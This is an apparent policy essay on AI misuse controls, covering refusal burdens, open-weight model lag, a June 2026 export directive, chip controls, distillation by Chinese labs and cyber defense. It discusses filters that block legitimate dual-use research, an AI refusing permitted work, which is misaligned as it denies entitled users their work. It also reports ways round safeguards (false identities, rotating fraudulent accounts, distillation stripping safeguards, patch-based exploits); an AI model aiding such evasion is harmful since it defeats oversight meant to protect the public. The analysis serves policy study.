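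Anthropic concludes that researchers linked to states of concern routinely get around its access rules. It doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, or that a biological attack assisted by Claude is near. The cases are weak evidence about terrorists, since nobody in them was a novice or belonged to a violent group. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so readers can't infer from them how common such work is or how much went unnoticed.

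In a broader search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. For most of those scientists, a ban on their country takes away a research tool without preventing a weapon.

The regional ban still gave Anthropic grounds to act. Anthropic could not establish what the toxin researchers intended, but it could establish that they were in a country it does not serve, and it banned them for that. American registration rules for listed germs help police in the same way.

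### Who pays for refusals

Refusals restrict only the customers of companies that take refusals seriously. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet.

There is no good public measure of how much legitimate work refusals block. AI companies are best placed to produce one, since they see the blocked requests. Anthropic's publications suggest that the burden on legitimate work is growing. The company aimed the filters on its 2025 models mainly at content that might help novices recreate known weapons. It launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries," because it could no longer rule out that its models would help a sophisticated user do dangerous work.

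In the inequality for judging a restriction, Anthropic accepted a higher *d* because it thought *b* had risen. That may be right, but it moves Fable 5 from a narrow rule toward a broad one.

The platform in the first biology case offers indirect evidence that filters burden legitimate researchers. Its developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to blocked answers, and they engineered the platform to give those customers something else. These customers were hardly typical, since some were doing the kind of research the filters exist to stop. A vaccine researcher who runs into the same filter has less reason to look for a reseller and may just do without the answer.

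Anthropic concludes that the strongest biology capabilities can be offered safely only through programs for trusted users, because a filter can't identify a user's intent. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but some of its evidence supports the conclusion. While seven Chinese laboratories were copying its public models on a large scale, it saw no such attempts against Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public, though it may have missed some.

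Vetting can miss some of the same people that filters miss, though. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organization, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could answer every interview question honestly and pass. The company would have to judge the institution and the government behind it, and honest scientists in distrusted countries would lose access whatever they were working on. Developing countries have made the same complaint about the Australia Group for decades.

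### How far behind open-weight models are

Keeping a model's weights closed withholds its capabilities only until somebody releases an equally good open model. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index combining many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Most recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

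These figures may understate the lag. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The secret ones are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident.

The most careful estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in a dangerous capability is for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that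 would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer such simulations.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, repeated the exercise in October with Epoch AI's index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Their estimate of 6-7 months is at the top of AISI's range. The gap may have widened again after closed models made an unusually large jump in April, or the two groups' tests may differ.

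None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against generalizing its results to other capabilities. This gap is serious because the case for closed weights is strongest for biological weapons.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. How much this is worth depends on how fast the defenders work. Suppose a new closed model reveals a batch of software flaws to defenders, and attackers get an open model that can find the same flaws once the lag has passed. If defenders steadily repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open when attackers arrive is:

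| Time defenders need to fix half the flaws | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 56% |

The repair times are invented, but the pattern would hold for other values. Cutting the lag from ten months to four quadruples the number of flaws that quick defenders leave open. Slow defenders lose less from the cut because they would have left most of their flaws open even with a ten-month lag.

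Biological defenses are slower than either row. If vaccines take years to develop, as Amodei says, a few months' notice isn't enough to make one. The lag would still keep attackers who rely on open models several months behind the frontier, but that helps only if the newest models are much more useful to them than slightly older ones. The Active Site trial suggests they may be, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled volunteers in 2025.

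Once open models catch up with closed ones, they are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a full run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack.

Lawful users lose benefits when weights stay closed. AISI lists private hosting that sends no data to the developer, adaptation to special tasks, and some kinds of safety research. Users who have downloaded a model can also be sure of keeping access to it, an assurance that Anthropic's customers found out in June 2026 they did not have.

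### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Reuters obtained the letter, and Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Lutnick's reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

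Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. It did so to be sure of complying, since an AI company does not normally know its users' nationalities. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they now needed a way to check nationality.

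The Commerce Department later authorized release to some trusted partners. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records that the department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after it began.

The directive fits the critics' claim better than any other AI control tried so far. Its targets were foreign intelligence services, but Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia. Determined users in those countries had been getting in under false identities, and a spy asked for their nationality would be unlikely to give the real one. An engineer in Germany or Japan who answered honestly would have lost access. The directive cut off spies only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which a company can't do for long.

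Nobody has published an estimate of what lawful users lost. Their direct loss was probably modest, because the suspension was short and they could still use Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so the customers it cut off could not read it.

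The damage to trust may last longer. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes concern among developers and customers that Washington had stretched laws on transferring technology to cover using it. A foreign company that has suddenly lost its supplier has good reason to prefer an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese.

Uren (2026) thought the order was pointless for a different reason, arguing on 26 June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier, so it was too late to reserve hacking skills for well-meaning users. "Moot" is too strong if open models are four to seven months behind, but a lag of that length supports a temporary head start much better than it does a permanent ban on foreigners.

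### Chips, and copying as a way around them

Export controls on chips don't depend on China's good faith. They restrict American sellers, who lose the business, and so also restrict the Chinese companies that would have bought the chips.

The best recent evidence on the effect of AI controls comes from Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the buildings to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were there.

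Researchers estimate that China's Horinger data center has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other big Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Because China has plenty of electricity, they attribute the gap to export controls, which limit both the performance and the efficiency of Huawei's chips.

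A single site that a chipmaker fills with its own chips is an imperfect measure of a whole country, but industry-wide figures are similar. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Smuggling would not easily close that gap. Huawei is mainly short of the specialized memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI calculated that smuggling in ten times as much of it as Huawei gets from domestic suppliers would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

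The Huawei figures leave out smuggled Nvidia chips, so if smuggling is as common as Amodei says, Chinese laboratories have more computing power than those figures suggest. The controls may also speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make them useless. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, though it expects Nvidia's chips to get more out of each unit of memory over the same period.

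The hardware figures fit Zuckerberg's view that the controls have slowed foreign laboratories. The effect is harder to see in the models, because Chinese companies still publish models only months behind the best American ones despite having much less computing power.

Distillation is part of the explanation. Since February 2026 Anthropic has caught seven Chinese laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It attributes more than 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. When Anthropic banned one group of fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

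A laboratory that copies a stronger model saves some of the computing power that chip controls were meant to deny it, and can also gain dangerous abilities. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over. If the copy is released with open weights, anyone can download it.

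Anthropic competes with these companies, and its counts of exchanges do not measure how much of a rival's progress came from copying rather than the rival's own research. Safeguards did hinder at least one campaign, however. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The safeguards did not stop Zhipu but, as with the bird flu researcher, left it with something less useful.

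### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

Cyber defense is the hardest case for restrictions because defenders need the same skills as attackers. The balance between them therefore depends partly on whether defenders fix the flaws that AI finds before attackers exploit them.

Attackers can still exploit a software flaw after developers have found and fixed it. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before the update reaches users, and the fix reveals the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported in *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research on the subject, that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that attackers could exploit flaws before users receive the update, but not that they have been doing so. The remedy is to ship updates faster, which doesn't require AI.

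Actual attackers have become faster. Anthropic describes thieves who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and a Russian espionage operation that automated altering its tools whenever security software recognized them. New detection methods used to slow attackers down for a while, but Anthropic now thinks capable attackers may be able to adapt faster than defenders can respond.

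All the hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have much tighter cyber safeguards. This could mean that the safeguards work, and Zhipu's retreat suggests they do. But the attackers managed serious break-ins without the strongest models, so keeping Fable and Mythos from them prevented only the extra harm those models would have added.

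Defenders have at least one public success with an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argues that a defense built against one attack will also work against a vast number of others. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because ransomware gangs need only a week to change their methods and hospitals can't adapt that fast.

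Both are probably right, but about different defenders. A technology company with its own security engineers resembles the case in the top row of the table on repair times, and it gains a lot from any model that finds flaws. A hospital runs software that other people wrote and may take months to install an update, so it gains little from having the model itself and is harmed when attackers have one. Restrictions on hacking tools therefore protect the hospital but hinder the technology company, unless the company gets vetted access.

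Giving defenders the strongest models first is the best compromise available, but it works only if they can use the head start. Under the June directive, defenders who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 instead lost them for 18 days. That is about a tenth of the four to seven months by which open models lag, and the open models kept improving in the meantime.

Current American policy also puts more of the burden on companies that keep control of their models. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently does not yet cover open-source ones. Reviewing the most capable models first makes sense, but review before release matters more for open models because their developers can't correct problems afterward, as developers of closed models can.

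### Predicting the first attack

Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, uses AI in its fighting and daily operations. These uses are far from a biological attack, but they show that at least some terrorist groups are interested in the technology.

In October 2026 Stephen Casper, Juelich and others published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. To make the debate easier to settle, it ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen.

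By emphasizing mistakes, they already disagree with the objection to restrictions. If an attack depends on choices that companies and governments could have made differently, better controls might have prevented it. Someone who thinks rule-breakers always find a way around controls would expect the attackers to succeed regardless of those choices.

Written predictions are valuable because both camps will be tempted to claim the first attack as proof that they were right. What the attack shows will depend largely on which model the attackers used. If they used a company's own service, investigators can ask why refusals and monitoring failed. If they downloaded an open-weight model, no monitoring could have stopped them, and the decision that mattered was to release it. Investigators would also need to establish whether the attackers could have done the same thing with a search engine, which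 is the hardest part to prove afterward.
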